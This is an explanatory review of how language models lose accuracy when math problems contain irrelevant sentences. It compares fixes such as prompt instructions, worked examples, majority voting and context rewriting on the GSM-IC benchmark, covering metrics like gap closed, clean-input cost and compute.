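# Fixes for language models distracted by irrelevant information: accuracy recovered, cost on clean inputs, and compute

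## How do you measure what a fix recovers and what it costs?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve fewer problems when the problems include irrelevant information, called distractors. Since 2023, researchers have proposed fixes ranging from adding one sentence to the prompt to retraining the model. Each recovers some of the lost accuracy but has drawbacks, so comparing them requires a common set of measures.

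In one grade-school math problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and then withdraws $4, leaving a balance of $76. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, answered correctly with each of the three prompting methods in an example from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers then added an irrelevant sentence before the question, saying that Lucy's mother's monthly rent is $10. With all three methods, Codex subtracted the rent and answered $66.

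The arithmetic in that wrong answer is correct (65 + 15 − 4 − 10 = 66), but the model's error was to use every number in the text. A distractor can also cause an error when the model leaves its number out of the calculation. In another of the paper's examples, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's soap costs $48. When the problem included a sentence about how often her neighbor buys shampoo, the model copied that sentence into its working, failed to account for each bar lasting two months, and answered $96.

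Codex is long out of date, but newer models are still distracted by irrelevant information. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks, with and without a red herring, and found that models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode.

### Five families of fix

Most of the fixes build on chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. The one that takes the least compute is instructed prompting, which adds a sentence telling the model it may ignore irrelevant information. Shi and colleagues used "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."

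Worked examples do the same thing by demonstration. The prompt opens with a solved problem that contains a distractor. In the 2023 paper's example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. The solution adds up the apples and never mentions Liz.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several answers to one problem and takes the most common. If twelve of twenty attempts at Lucy's problem end in $76 and eight in $66, the vote returns $76, but it returns the wrong answer if most of the attempts use the stray $10.

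A fourth family of fixes removes the distractor before the model answers. In context rewriting, a model restates the input without its irrelevant parts and then answers from the restatement. *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) gives an example in which the correct answer is that Mary has 25 pieces of candy, but the problem also mentions Max's 1,000 extra books. Meta's Llama 2 included the books in its equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem first, it left out Max and answered 25. Filtering changes the input less, because it deletes the sentences or passages judged irrelevant and leaves the rest as written.

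Finally, developers can change the model itself through further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example inputs with target outputs, while reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *DAGGER*, a study of math problems in Bangla, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) needed 3,000 complete target solutions from a stronger model for the supervised stage, but only questions and their final answers for the reinforcement stage. Neither stage used problems with distractors added on purpose. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did train on strong distractors in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, and report gains on problems both similar to and unlike the training ones.

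Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning-trained models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, even when not asked to.

### Four measures

Clean accuracy, C, is the share of problems a model gets right when no distractor is present. Distracted accuracy, D, is the share of the same problems it gets right when one is. With "base" for the model without the fix and "fix" for the model with it, the measure that gets most of the attention is

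gap closed = (D_fix − D_base) / (C_base − D_base)

The share of lost accuracy that a fix recovers is the distracted accuracy it adds, divided by the accuracy the unfixed model lost to distractors. Zero means the fix left distracted accuracy unchanged, and 100% means the fixed model does as well on distracted problems as the unfixed model did on clean ones. Weston and Sukhbaatar call the prompt with the distractor removed the oracle prompt, and treat the score on it, C_base, as an approximate upper bound on what any fix could reach.

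Three more quantities go with it:

- remaining gap = C_fix − D_fix, the difference that distractors still make once the fix is in place
- clean-input cost = C_base − C_fix, the accuracy the fix loses on problems that had nothing wrong with them
- compute multiple = generated tokens (the word fragments in which models write) or model calls with the fix, divided by those without it

An invented fix makes these concrete. Suppose it rewrites the problem in one call and answers in a second.

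| | Clean accuracy | Distracted accuracy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fix | 90 | 70 | 1 |
| With the fix | 88 | 85 | 2 |

Distractors lower the unfixed model's accuracy by 20 points, and the fix recovers 15 of those points, or 75% of the gap. The fixed model still scores 3 points lower with distractors (85%) than on clean inputs (88%). The fix also lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 2 points, perhaps because the rewriting step sometimes deletes something the problem needs. It doubles the number of model calls.

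The compute multiple could be quite different if measured in tokens. If the rewrite takes 60 tokens and the solution 200, the multiple is 1.3. Weston and Sukhbaatar note that the extra compute for their method depends on how much text the model has to copy out again. Self-consistency with twenty samples uses about twenty times the tokens of one sample. An instruction adds no calls and only a few words of input. Most of the compute for training is used once, before anyone uses the model, and the multiple does not include it.

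Long reasoning can also require much more compute. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares one small model from Alibaba's open Qwen family with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and average token use from 1,943 to 8,728, a compute multiple of 4.5.

That multiple also depends on the input. Distractors make some models write more, so a multiple measured only on clean inputs will tend to understate the extra compute. In Al Nazi and colleagues' tests on Bangla problems, the reasoning-trained Qwen 3 4B averaged 2,068 tokens on clean problems and 3,842 on problems with distractors. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model using ordinary chain of thought, hardly changed (706 and 680). Calculated from their table, replacing Gemma with Qwen would therefore use about 2.9 times as many tokens on clean problems and 5.7 times as many on distracted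 ones. These multiples are rough because the two models tokenize Bangla text differently. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found that the more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more reasoning tokens models used and the lower their accuracy fell.

### When a fix pays for itself

A clean-input cost matters because real inputs are a mixture, and whoever runs the model usually has to apply the fix to all of them. Let p be the share of inputs that contain a distractor. In the invented example, overall accuracy is

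without the fix: 90(1 − p) + 70p = 90 − 20p

with the fix: 88(1 − p) + 85p = 88 − 3p

The fix wins when 88 − 3p is greater than 90 − 20p, which is to say when 17p > 2. The break-even share is 2/17, or about 12%. If fewer than one input in eight or so has a distractor, the fix lowers overall accuracy even though it closes three quarters of the gap. The general form is

break-even share = clean-input cost / (clean-input cost + D_fix − D_base)

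The break-even share depends heavily on how much accuracy a fix loses on clean inputs, and earlier work has seen large drops. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) trained an older kind of language system, a film-review classifier, to withstand swapped words. The classifier's accuracy on clean reviews was 81%, against 89% for the normally trained version. In the invented example, an 8-point drop with the same 15-point gain would raise the break-even share from 12% to 35%.

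The formula does not include compute. The hypothetical fix doubles the number of calls, and at p = 20% it raises overall accuracy from 86.0% to 87.4%. Whether that 1.4-point gain justifies the extra calls depends on how serious a wrong answer is. At p = 50%, the same number of extra calls gains 6.5 points.

### Where the ratio misleads

Gap closed compares the fixed model's accuracy on problems with irrelevant information to the unfixed model's accuracy on clean ones. The comparison is fair only if the fix barely changes clean accuracy, but some fixes raise accuracy on both kinds of problem.

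In an extreme case from 2023, Shi and colleagues tested Codex with a prompt that had no worked example, only the phrase "Let's think step by step". It scored 44.0 on clean problems and 29.0 on distracted ones. With self-consistency, a majority vote over twenty samples, it scored 76.0 and 64.3. Dividing the 35.3-point gain on distracted problems by the original 15.0-point gap gives 235% of the gap closed, yet the gap between clean and distracted scores only shrank to 11.7 points. Most of the gain came from the vote improving a weak method on all problems, with or without a distractor.

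Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a different kind of damage in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They planted an error in the first stage of a chain of model calls, then repaired the chain by showing the later stages the original problem again. On Qwen3-14B, the repair also raised accuracy when there was no planted error, from 0.567 to 0.867. Recovery was 1.059 relative to the unrepaired chain's score without the planted error, apparently more than full recovery, but 0.692 relative to the repaired chain's score without it. They call the value above 1 a "denominator effect" and give the two ratios separate names throughout, which seems right.

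The remaining gap has the opposite weakness. A useless fix that lowered clean accuracy from 90 to 70 and left distracted accuracy at 70 would have a remaining gap of zero. Its gap closed would also be zero, and it would lose 20 points on clean inputs. A reader needs both measures, because the gap closed shows whether accuracy on distracted problems improved and the remaining gap shows whether distractors still reduce accuracy. The four underlying accuracies are more useful than either measure when a paper reports them.

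A small denominator also makes the ratio unreliable. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) uses the same formula for another purpose and warns that when the denominator is close to zero, tiny changes in score yield enormous percentages. One gap in Al Nazi and colleagues' table may be small enough to cause this problem. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 26.4 on 250 clean problems and 23.2 with distractors, a gap of 3.2 points. One more or one fewer correct answer on the clean problems would change the gap to 3.6 or 2.8 points, so a fix that added 3 points of distracted accuracy could have closed anywhere from 83% to 107% of it.

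The accuracy a model loses to distractors also depends on who wrote them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, tested Llama 2 7B on several altered versions of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. The model scored 62.00 on the clean problems. It lost 5.75 points on an existing version with distractors and 21.76 on their own, harder version. A 5-point improvement would close 87% of the smaller gap but 23% of the larger one, so the percentage of the gap closed isn't comparable across benchmarks.

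All of these measures also compare totals, so gains on some problems can hide losses on others. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of research agents that meet misleading evidence, shows that the drop in accuracy equals the number of problems solved only when clean, minus the number solved only when noisy, divided by the total number of problems. A fall from 90 to 70 on a hundred problems could be 20 losses, or 28 losses and 8 lucky gains. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in correcting the scores of models that have memorized test questions. If a correction leaves half the questions too low and the other half too high by the same amount, the average gap is zero even though every question's score is still wrong. The paper proposes sampling many answers per question and comparing the results question by question. Likewise, a fix for distractors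 can close 100% of the gap while breaking some problems and repairing others.

### GSM-IC, the benchmark behind most of the comparisons

Shi and colleagues built GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context) from GSM8K. They drew 1,000 problems at random from its training set, kept 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. The 100 base problems need two to seven steps, and 60 need only two.

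The sentences come from templates with blanks, and three factors vary:

- Topic. An in-topic sentence stays close to the story. For a problem about a girl buying fairground tickets, it might give the distance someone rides to the bus station. An off-topic one might give a person's shoe size.
- Names. The person in the sentence may be connected to a character in the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") or a stranger (Ada, Jack).
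- Size of numbers. A number counts as in-range if it lies within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, and as out-of-range otherwise.

Each problem got eight sentence templates, ten names and eight numbers. Combining them all would make 64,000 variants across the 100 base problems, but the actual total is 58,052, presumably because some templates lack a blank for a name or a number. The team checked by hand that the added sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answer. Where an addition made a pronoun ambiguous, they reworded the question. For example, when the added sentence mentioned Kim's mother, "how many does she have left" became "how many does Kim have left". To save money, they ran their experiments on a random sample of 4,000 variants that covers all 100 base problems.

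This care keeps the distractors from changing the answer, but it also makes them easier to spot. Yang, Li and colleagues object that a sentence about a new character or an unrelated subject is easy to recognize as irrelevant, and that a model could learn the pattern. Their own distractors are about things already in the story, such as the number of slices in a pizza size nobody ordered. However, they relied on GPT-3.5 to check that the answers stayed the same, so some of the larger accuracy drop they report may come from problems whose answers did change.

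GSM-IC has three scores. Micro accuracy, called distracted accuracy in this report, is the share of all variants a method gets right. Macro accuracy is the share of base problems for which the method gets every variant right. Normalized accuracy is either score divided by the method's accuracy on the base problems, which have no distractors. For Codex with chain-of-thought prompting, micro accuracy was 72.4% and base accuracy was 95.0%, so normalized micro accuracy was 76.2%.

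Macro accuracy is much stricter than micro accuracy. The 4,000 variants come to about forty per base problem, so a method that failed one variant of every base problem would have a micro accuracy of about 97.5% and a macro accuracy of zero. Macro accuracy also falls as the number of variants per problem grows. A method with an independent 99% chance of solving each variant would solve all forty for only about two thirds of the base problems. Macro scores from samples of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

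Normalized accuracy is easier to compare across methods, but it divides by clean accuracy, so a method can improve it by getting worse on clean problems. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the drop rate, which is one minus normalized accuracy, is also asymmetric. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −700%, so a few large rises can dominate an average over many problems.

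The choice of base problems matters more than any of this when interpreting the scores. The clean set includes only problems that at least one of the tested methods could solve, so those methods score very high on it. Chain of thought scores 95.0 on the clean set and 60.3 on the wider GSM8K development set. Least-to-most prompting, which has the model split a problem into smaller ones first, scores 94.0 and 59.8.

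The filter is sensible because a problem the model cannot solve anyway can't be used to measure distraction. But chain of thought's 22.6-point loss on GSM-IC was measured on problems picked partly because chain of thought had already solved them. Some of those successes were probably fragile, and a harmless rewording might have made the model fail on them too. GSM-IC has no variants with a harmless rewording, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from this fragility. The 22.6-point figure also doesn't carry over to ordinary GSM8K problems, where a method that starts near 60% accuracy has fewer correct answers to lose and may be less reliable to begin with.

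A hundred base problems are also too few to detect a small loss of accuracy on clean inputs. The 2-point loss that determined the break-even share in the invented example would be a difference of two problems. Shi and colleagues instead tested for this loss on the full development set.

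## How do instructions, worked examples and repeated sampling compare on the same problems?

Shi and colleagues tested instructions, worked examples and voting on the same 4,000 distracted problems, so their results can be compared directly. They used two OpenAI models, code-davinci-002 (the Codex model from the bank-balance example) and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback to follow instructions better. Both are far behind current models, so the ranking of the fixes is more useful today than any single score.

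Most runs used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step and gives one answer. For the vote, the team sampled 20 answers to each problem at temperature 0.7, so that less probable tokens were sometimes picked, and took the most common answer, breaking ties at random.

The fixes were combined with chain of thought, zero-shot chain of thought (no solved problem in the prompt), least-to-most prompting (smaller questions first) and program prompting, in which the model writes a short Python program and an interpreter runs it.

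### The added text

The instruction goes at the top of the prompt and has two sentences. The first asks the model to solve grade-school math problems, and the second tells it that it may ignore irrelevant information. The first sentence alone made no significant difference, so the gain comes from the second.

The distractor example is an even smaller edit. It adds the short sentence about Liz's peaches to the solved problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples and leaves the solution unchanged. The prompt doesn't explain why the peaches don't count, so the model has to infer it from a solution that omits them.

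### Accuracy recovered

The table gives results for code-davinci-002. It lists each fix's accuracy on problems with irrelevant information, followed in brackets by the gap closed, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

| Prompting method | Clean, no fix | Distracted, no fix | Instruction | Distractor example | Both | 20-sample vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 (24%) | 76.8 (19%) | 78.1 (25%) | 88.1 (69%) |
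| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 (19%) | 80.7 (19%) | 82.8 (32%) | 93.4 (96%) |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 (8%) | 62.2 (27%) | 63.2 (31%) | 74.6 (71%) |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 (10%) | – | – | 64.3 (235%) |

With chain of thought, the instruction and the distractor example each recover around a fifth of the lost accuracy, and using both recovers little more than the instruction alone. Their separate gains add up to 9.8 points, but the combined gain was 5.7, so they probably help on many of the same problems.

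The instruction's one-point lead over the example means very little, because one point is 40 variants, about as many as GSM-IC's 4,000-problem sample has for a single base problem. But with program prompting, the example recovers more than three times as much accuracy as the instruction. An example program with no variable for Liz may show the model what to leave out more concretely than a sentence can.

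With chain of thought, the distractor example also helped more on in-topic sentences, which were more distracting, than on off-topic ones. It raised accuracy from 63.1 to 70.2 on in-topic sentences and from 80.7 to 82.7 on off-topic ones. With least-to-most prompting, it helped less on in-topic sentences (2.2 points) than on off-topic ones (4.1 points), so these results are weak evidence that examples teach a model to handle one kind of distractor.

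On text-davinci-003 with chain-of-thought prompting, the instruction raised accuracy from 68.4% to 71.3%, closing 25% of the gap to the 80.0% scored on clean problems. With least-to-most prompting, the gap was only 4.7 points and the instruction closed 9% of it, a gain of 0.4 points, or 16 of 4,000 variants. The team did not run the vote on this model.

The instruction also raised accuracy on DROP, a set of questions about passages that naturally contain irrelevant detail, such as football reports. The gain was 1.0 to 2.6 points across the two models and two prompting methods. DROP has no clean versions of its passages, so this gain can't be compared with the accuracy lost to distraction, but it suggests that the instruction also helps when researchers haven't planted the irrelevant sentences.

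Voting over repeated samples recovers much more accuracy than either edit to the prompt. It also raises accuracy on clean inputs, from 95.0% to 96.0% with chain of thought and from 94.0% to 99.0% with least-to-most prompting. Distractors still lower accuracy with the vote in place, by 7.9 points with chain of thought (down from 22.6) and 5.6 points with least-to-most (down from 16.5), so the gap between clean and distracted accuracy shrinks by about two thirds in both cases. Measured against clean accuracy without the vote, the share of the gap closed is 69% for chain of thought and 96% for least-to-most. The 96% overstates the improvement because the vote also raises clean accuracy by 5 points.

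The 235% ratio for zero-shot chain of thought is the extreme case discussed earlier, where the vote mostly improved a weak method on all problems. The instruction barely helped this method, perhaps because most of its errors had nothing to do with distractors. Even without distractors, it solved fewer than half of the problems.

Shi and colleagues did not combine the vote with the instruction or the distractor example, so their GSM-IC results don't show whether these low-compute fixes improve accuracy beyond the vote alone.

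### Accuracy on clean problems

Shi and colleagues tested whether the edited prompts lower accuracy on clean inputs, using the GSM8K development set of 1,000 problems and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems made by altering existing ones. With chain of thought, the instruction lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 60.3% to 58.8% and raised it on SVAMP from 77.6% to 78.7%. With the distractor example, accuracy was 59.3% on GSM8K and 79.1% on SVAMP. They conclude that neither edit causes a drop.

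A loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K is 15 of the 1,000 problems. At this level of accuracy, each score has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 1.5 points. The difference between two prompts tested on the same problems varies somewhat less than that by chance. If the instruction changed the outcome on 100 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of half a point.

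A consistent loss looks unlikely given the results for the other prompting methods. Three methods with three edits each (instruction, example, or both) give nine comparisons per benchmark. The average change, calculated from the paper's table, is −0.03 points on GSM8K and +0.8 on SVAMP. Individual changes range from −1.5 to +2.7 points, about what chance would produce.

Still, a small loss of accuracy on clean problems matters when the gain on distracted ones is also small. The instruction added 5.4 points on distracted problems, so if its true loss on clean ones were 1.5 points, it would raise overall accuracy only when more than about 22% of problems contained distractors. With a loss of 3.5 points, that share would rise to about 39%, and with no loss the instruction would be worth adding to every prompt. These shares are rough, because the loss comes from the full development set and the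 gain from GSM-IC's easier problems. If one in ten inputs contains a distractor, the 2023 data aren't enough to tell whether the instruction helps overall.

### Four examples instead of one

The main experiment used a prompt with one solved two-step problem. Shi and colleagues compared it with a prompt of four examples with longer solutions, which earlier work had reported as the best chain-of-thought prompt on GSM8K.

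| Prompt | Clean GSM8K | Distracted, two-step problems | Distracted, longer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 60.3 | 73.6 | 70.8 |
| Four examples | 66.3 | 78.0 | 69.4 |
| One example, with instruction | 58.8 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| Four examples, with instruction | 66.5 | 79.2 | 70.6 |

Without the instruction, the four-example prompt scored 6 points higher than the one-example prompt on clean problems but 1.4 points lower on distracted problems of more than two steps, a drop small enough to be chance. With the instruction, it scored 7.7 points higher on clean problems but 5.4 points lower on the longer distracted ones.

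Weighting the two columns by their share of the variants gives an overall accuracy on problems with irrelevant information of about 74.5 for the four-example prompt and 75.7 with the instruction added. The instruction raised accuracy by about 1.2 points with the four-example prompt and 5.4 with the short one. Tuning on clean problems alone would have led to the four-example prompt, which was less accurate on problems with irrelevant information than the short prompt with the instruction.

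Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model follows the examples too closely. Another possibility is that reading several multi-step solutions makes the model more likely to use every number in the problem. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why a vote works

Voting over repeated samples corrects errors that vary from sample to sample. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives the usual argument that if each sample has a better than even chance of being right, and samples err independently, the majority of a large enough number of samples is almost certainly right. Even a correct answer that appears in only 30% of samples can win the vote if the wrong answers are scattered over many values. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) similarly describes correct answers as clustering while errors disperse.

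For example, suppose 7 of 20 samples for the problem about Lucy's bank balance give the correct answer, $76. If no wrong answer appears more than three times, the vote returns $76. If eight samples subtract the rent and give $66, the vote returns $66.

The GSM-IC results show how far real errors depart from the independent case. If every sample had an independent 72.4% chance of being right, a majority of 20 would be right about 98% of the time, counting half of the ties as wins. The observed figure was 88.1%. (This is the cautious version of the calculation. The vote needs only the most common answer, so scattered errors would push the prediction higher.)

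Part of the shortfall could come from sampling, because the 72.4% is the accuracy of greedy decoding and answers sampled at temperature 0.7 may be less accurate. But sampled accuracy would have to fall to about 63% for independent errors to give a majority vote of 88%. Results on the clean problems also suggest that errors are not independent. At 95% accuracy with independent errors, a 20-sample vote would solve all 100 base problems, but the actual vote solved 96.

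The likelier explanation is that errors cluster by problem, so that the model is usually right on some problems and usually wrong on others. Voting raises accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second. Suppose the model gives the right answer 78% of the time on 88% of the problems and 31% of the time on the other 12%. One sample would then be right 72.4% of the time overall, as in the experiment. If the wrong samples mostly agree with each other, a 20-sample vote is right almost always in the first group and about 4% of the time in the second, for a total of 88.2%. Many other mixtures would fit just as well, but all of them must include a group of problems on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

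Macro accuracy is the share of base problems a method solves no matter which irrelevant sentence is added. With the vote, it was 45% for least-to-most prompting, the highest of any method, and 30% for chain of thought. The best result without a vote was 28%.

These scores are low, but higher than they would be if errors were independent. A method with an independent 93.4% chance on each of 40 variants would get all 40 right for about 6.5% of base problems. The observed figure is 45%, so the failures are concentrated in certain base problems. Even on those problems, least-to-most prompting with the vote solved most variants. It got about 264 wrong across 55 base problems, or roughly five out of 40 each. The vote seems to fail when certain problems are paired with certain irrelevant sentences.

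### Where the vote stops

At least one of the 20 samples was correct on 99.7% of the problems with both chain of thought and least-to-most prompting, and on 96.5% with zero-shot chain of thought. With chain of thought, the vote chose a wrong answer on 11.6% of the problems even though a correct one was among the samples. Shi and colleagues took this as a sign that a better way of choosing among samples might recover more accuracy.

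That 99.7% is a generous upper bound, because a problem counts as solved if just one of 20 samples is correct. The answers are positive integers, often small, so a model can reach them by luck or through two errors that cancel. It's also hard to tell which sample is correct without the answer key.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes two obstacles to correcting a wrong majority vote. The samples may not contain a correct answer, or the method may fail to identify one that is there. The study counts a change from a wrong voted answer to a right one as a rescue and the reverse as a regression, because the change in overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two.

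So far, a model's own confidence has not helped much in choosing among its sampled answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight open models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

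The same study measured how often wrong answers agree. For a problem with n wrong samples, of which n_a give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

with the sum taken over all the different wrong answers. It is the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random have the same answer. If eight samples are wrong about Lucy's balance and all eight give $66, C is 1. If five give $66 and the other three give three different amounts, C is 20/56, or 0.36.

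Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both modes. Thinking raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model on competition math. It also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. With thinking on, the models make fewer errors, but those errors agree more often. Althoubi finds that these two effects roughly cancel, so voting helps about as much with thinking on as with it off.

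Those benchmarks had no planted distractors, and Shi and colleagues do not report how wrong answers were distributed on GSM-IC. But a distractor seems likely to raise the collision index, because one stray number in a simple problem tends to lead to one particular wrong sum, as with the $10 rent. If so, distractors cause the kind of error that voting is worst at removing, which would help explain why the gap remains after 20 samples.

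Voting can hurt on harder problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

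Both results can be true because the losses and gains differ in size. If a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time and usually gives one particular wrong answer, a majority vote lowers its chance of being correct to nearly zero, a loss of about 20 points. If it answers correctly 55% of the time, a vote raises that chance to nearly 100%, a gain of about 45 points. Voting can therefore hurt on most problems and still raise average accuracy slightly. The handbook's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples may not hold for an individual problem, and it holds for the average only when the model's most common answer is usually right. On GSM-IC it usually was, because at least one of the tested methods had already solved each base problem.

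### Compute

The instruction adds 15 words to the input and no model calls, and the distractor example adds four words. The vote generates 20 full solutions, which takes about 20 times the compute of a single solution. For chain of thought, the instruction recovered 5.4 points with almost no extra compute, and the vote recovered 15.7 points.

The samples are independent, so a provider can run them in parallel and the user waits little longer than for one. The total cost still grows with the number of samples, and it can include the prompt as well as the answers. In *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation* (2025), a ten-sample vote on Llama 3.1 8B used 10,935 tokens (about 1,100 per sample), and a five-sample vote on Qwen 2.5 32B used 3,856 (about 770 per sample).

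Smaller votes probably gain more accuracy per sample. In the invented mixture above, five samples would reach 83.6%, with about 70% of the gain from 20 samples for a quarter of the compute. The handbook puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 samples. It also cites a 40-sample vote that raised Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, whose problems had no added distractors. That 17.9-point gain is larger than the one the vote gave chain of thought on GSM-IC, which supports reading the vote as a general accuracy boost that also helps with distractors.

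Stopping early can also save compute. Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise, it went on to a 64-sample vote. The rule averaged 40.4 samples per question for Qwen and 45.6 for Llama, and its accuracy was within about 0.1 points of the full vote's. Such a rule might save more on GSM-IC's easier problems, where samples should agree more often, but it would not fix cases where most samples agree on the wrong answer. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and Llama's 28.6%.

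### Newer models

Later work on these fixes mostly supports the 2023 results for instructions, and makes the case for distractor examples more complicated.

Some evidence for instructions comes from outside math. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) added a sentence telling models to reason only from the target object's own visual attributes. Accuracy on images with distracting objects rose, and the models' written reasoning mentioned fewer of the distractors' attributes.

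*Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) tested five models of that year on math problems with and without irrelevant numbers, giving them zero, one or two worked examples. On the simple problems, average accuracy with irrelevant numbers rose from 65.1% with no example to 72.1% with one and 72.8% with two. Calculations from the paper's table show that one example closed 26% of the gap between accuracy with and without irrelevant numbers, and two closed 28%, close to what Shi and colleagues found. On the complex problems, one example lowered average accuracy with irrelevant numbers slightly, from 69.9% to 69.0%, and two raised it to 72.8%.

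Individual models vary a lot around these averages. One worked example raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 65.6% to 82.0% on simple distracted problems and lowered Reka Flash from 62.3% to 60.7%. The problem sets also look small. Most scores on the simple distracted problems are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that Reka Flash's drop amounts to one more wrong answer.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They added irrelevant material to some or all of the correct worked examples in prompts, leaving the answers correct. For instance, they added the marbles' weight in kilograms to a problem about counting marbles. They kept the test questions unchanged, so the experiment measures how much distractors in the examples hurt performance on problems with nothing added.

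The math problems came from the same collection as those in *Cutting Through the Noise*. Each math prompt had 16 examples, and each logic prompt had eight. The table compares prompts in which no example contained irrelevant material with prompts in which every example did.

| Task and model | No examples altered | All examples altered | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex math, Llama 2 7B | 50.5 | 28.2 | −22.3 |
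| Complex math, Llama 2 70B | 53.4 | 55.9 | +2.5 |
| Hard logic, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8 | 51.9 | −5.9 |
| Hard logic, Llama 3.1 70B | 75.0 | 69.7 | −5.3 |
| Hard logic, Qwen2.5 14B | 74.5 | 67.6 | −6.9 |
| Hard logic, Gemma 4 31B | 85.9 | 84.6 | −1.3 |
| Hard logic, Qwen3.5 27B | 87.1 | 86.6 | −0.5 |

Llama 2 7B lost a lot. Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly lower on hard logic problems with examples that contained distractors (51.9) than with no examples (53.0). The largest recent models lost about a point or less, and hardly any model changed on easy logic problems. The math tests used only Llama 2, a 2023 family, so the evidence on newer models comes from the logic tests. In those tests the researchers also shuffled the premises, so the distractors may not account for the whole loss.

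Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss of accuracy on clean inputs, but they used only one example, with four extra words. Qiu and colleagues altered up to 16 examples. When they altered only four of the 16, Llama 2 7B lost 3.7 points on complex math, which is within the run-to-run variation. Adding a distractor to one example may well be harmless even if adding them to 16 is not.

Qiu and colleagues explain the losses by arguing that examples show a model what kind of input to expect, as well as how to solve a problem. Let m be the share of the model's attention, in a loose sense, that goes to the altered examples. If all examples count equally and four of 16 are altered, m is 0.25, and removing one altered example lowers it to 3/15, or 0.20. Adding an altered example raises m, which hurts on clean questions if errors there rise with m and helps on altered questions if errors there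 fall with m. They present this as a way of thinking about the results, not a full account of what happens inside the model.

They tested the second half of that prediction on sentiment classification, editing the test sentences in the same way as the examples. The edits changed the meaning, for instance by turning "I can say" into "I can't say", and the researchers updated the labels to match, so these are not distractors in this report's sense. Replacing all the ordinary examples with edited ones raised accuracy on the edited test sentences for 11 of 15 models. Qwen2.5 32B went from 37.3% to 99.2%, while Gemma 4 31B stayed at 99.9%. Three models got worse, including the two smallest, Gemma 4 2B (46.1% to 28.8%) and Qwen3.5 2B (39.2% to 15.8%).

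## Does removing the irrelevant text before answering recover more?

Context rewriting and filtering remove the distractor before the model answers, while instructions, worked examples and votes leave it in the prompt. In most direct comparisons, removing it recovers more accuracy than telling the model to ignore it. But the share of lost accuracy recovered ranges from under a tenth to over nine tenths, and removal can take out text the model needs.

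### Answering from a rewritten problem

Weston and Sukhbaatar's System 2 Attention calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model gets the original text and is prompted to extract the related and useful part under two labels, one for the context and one for the question. In the second call, it gets only the extracted text and a request to solve the problem. Without the labels, some models copied the context and left out the question.

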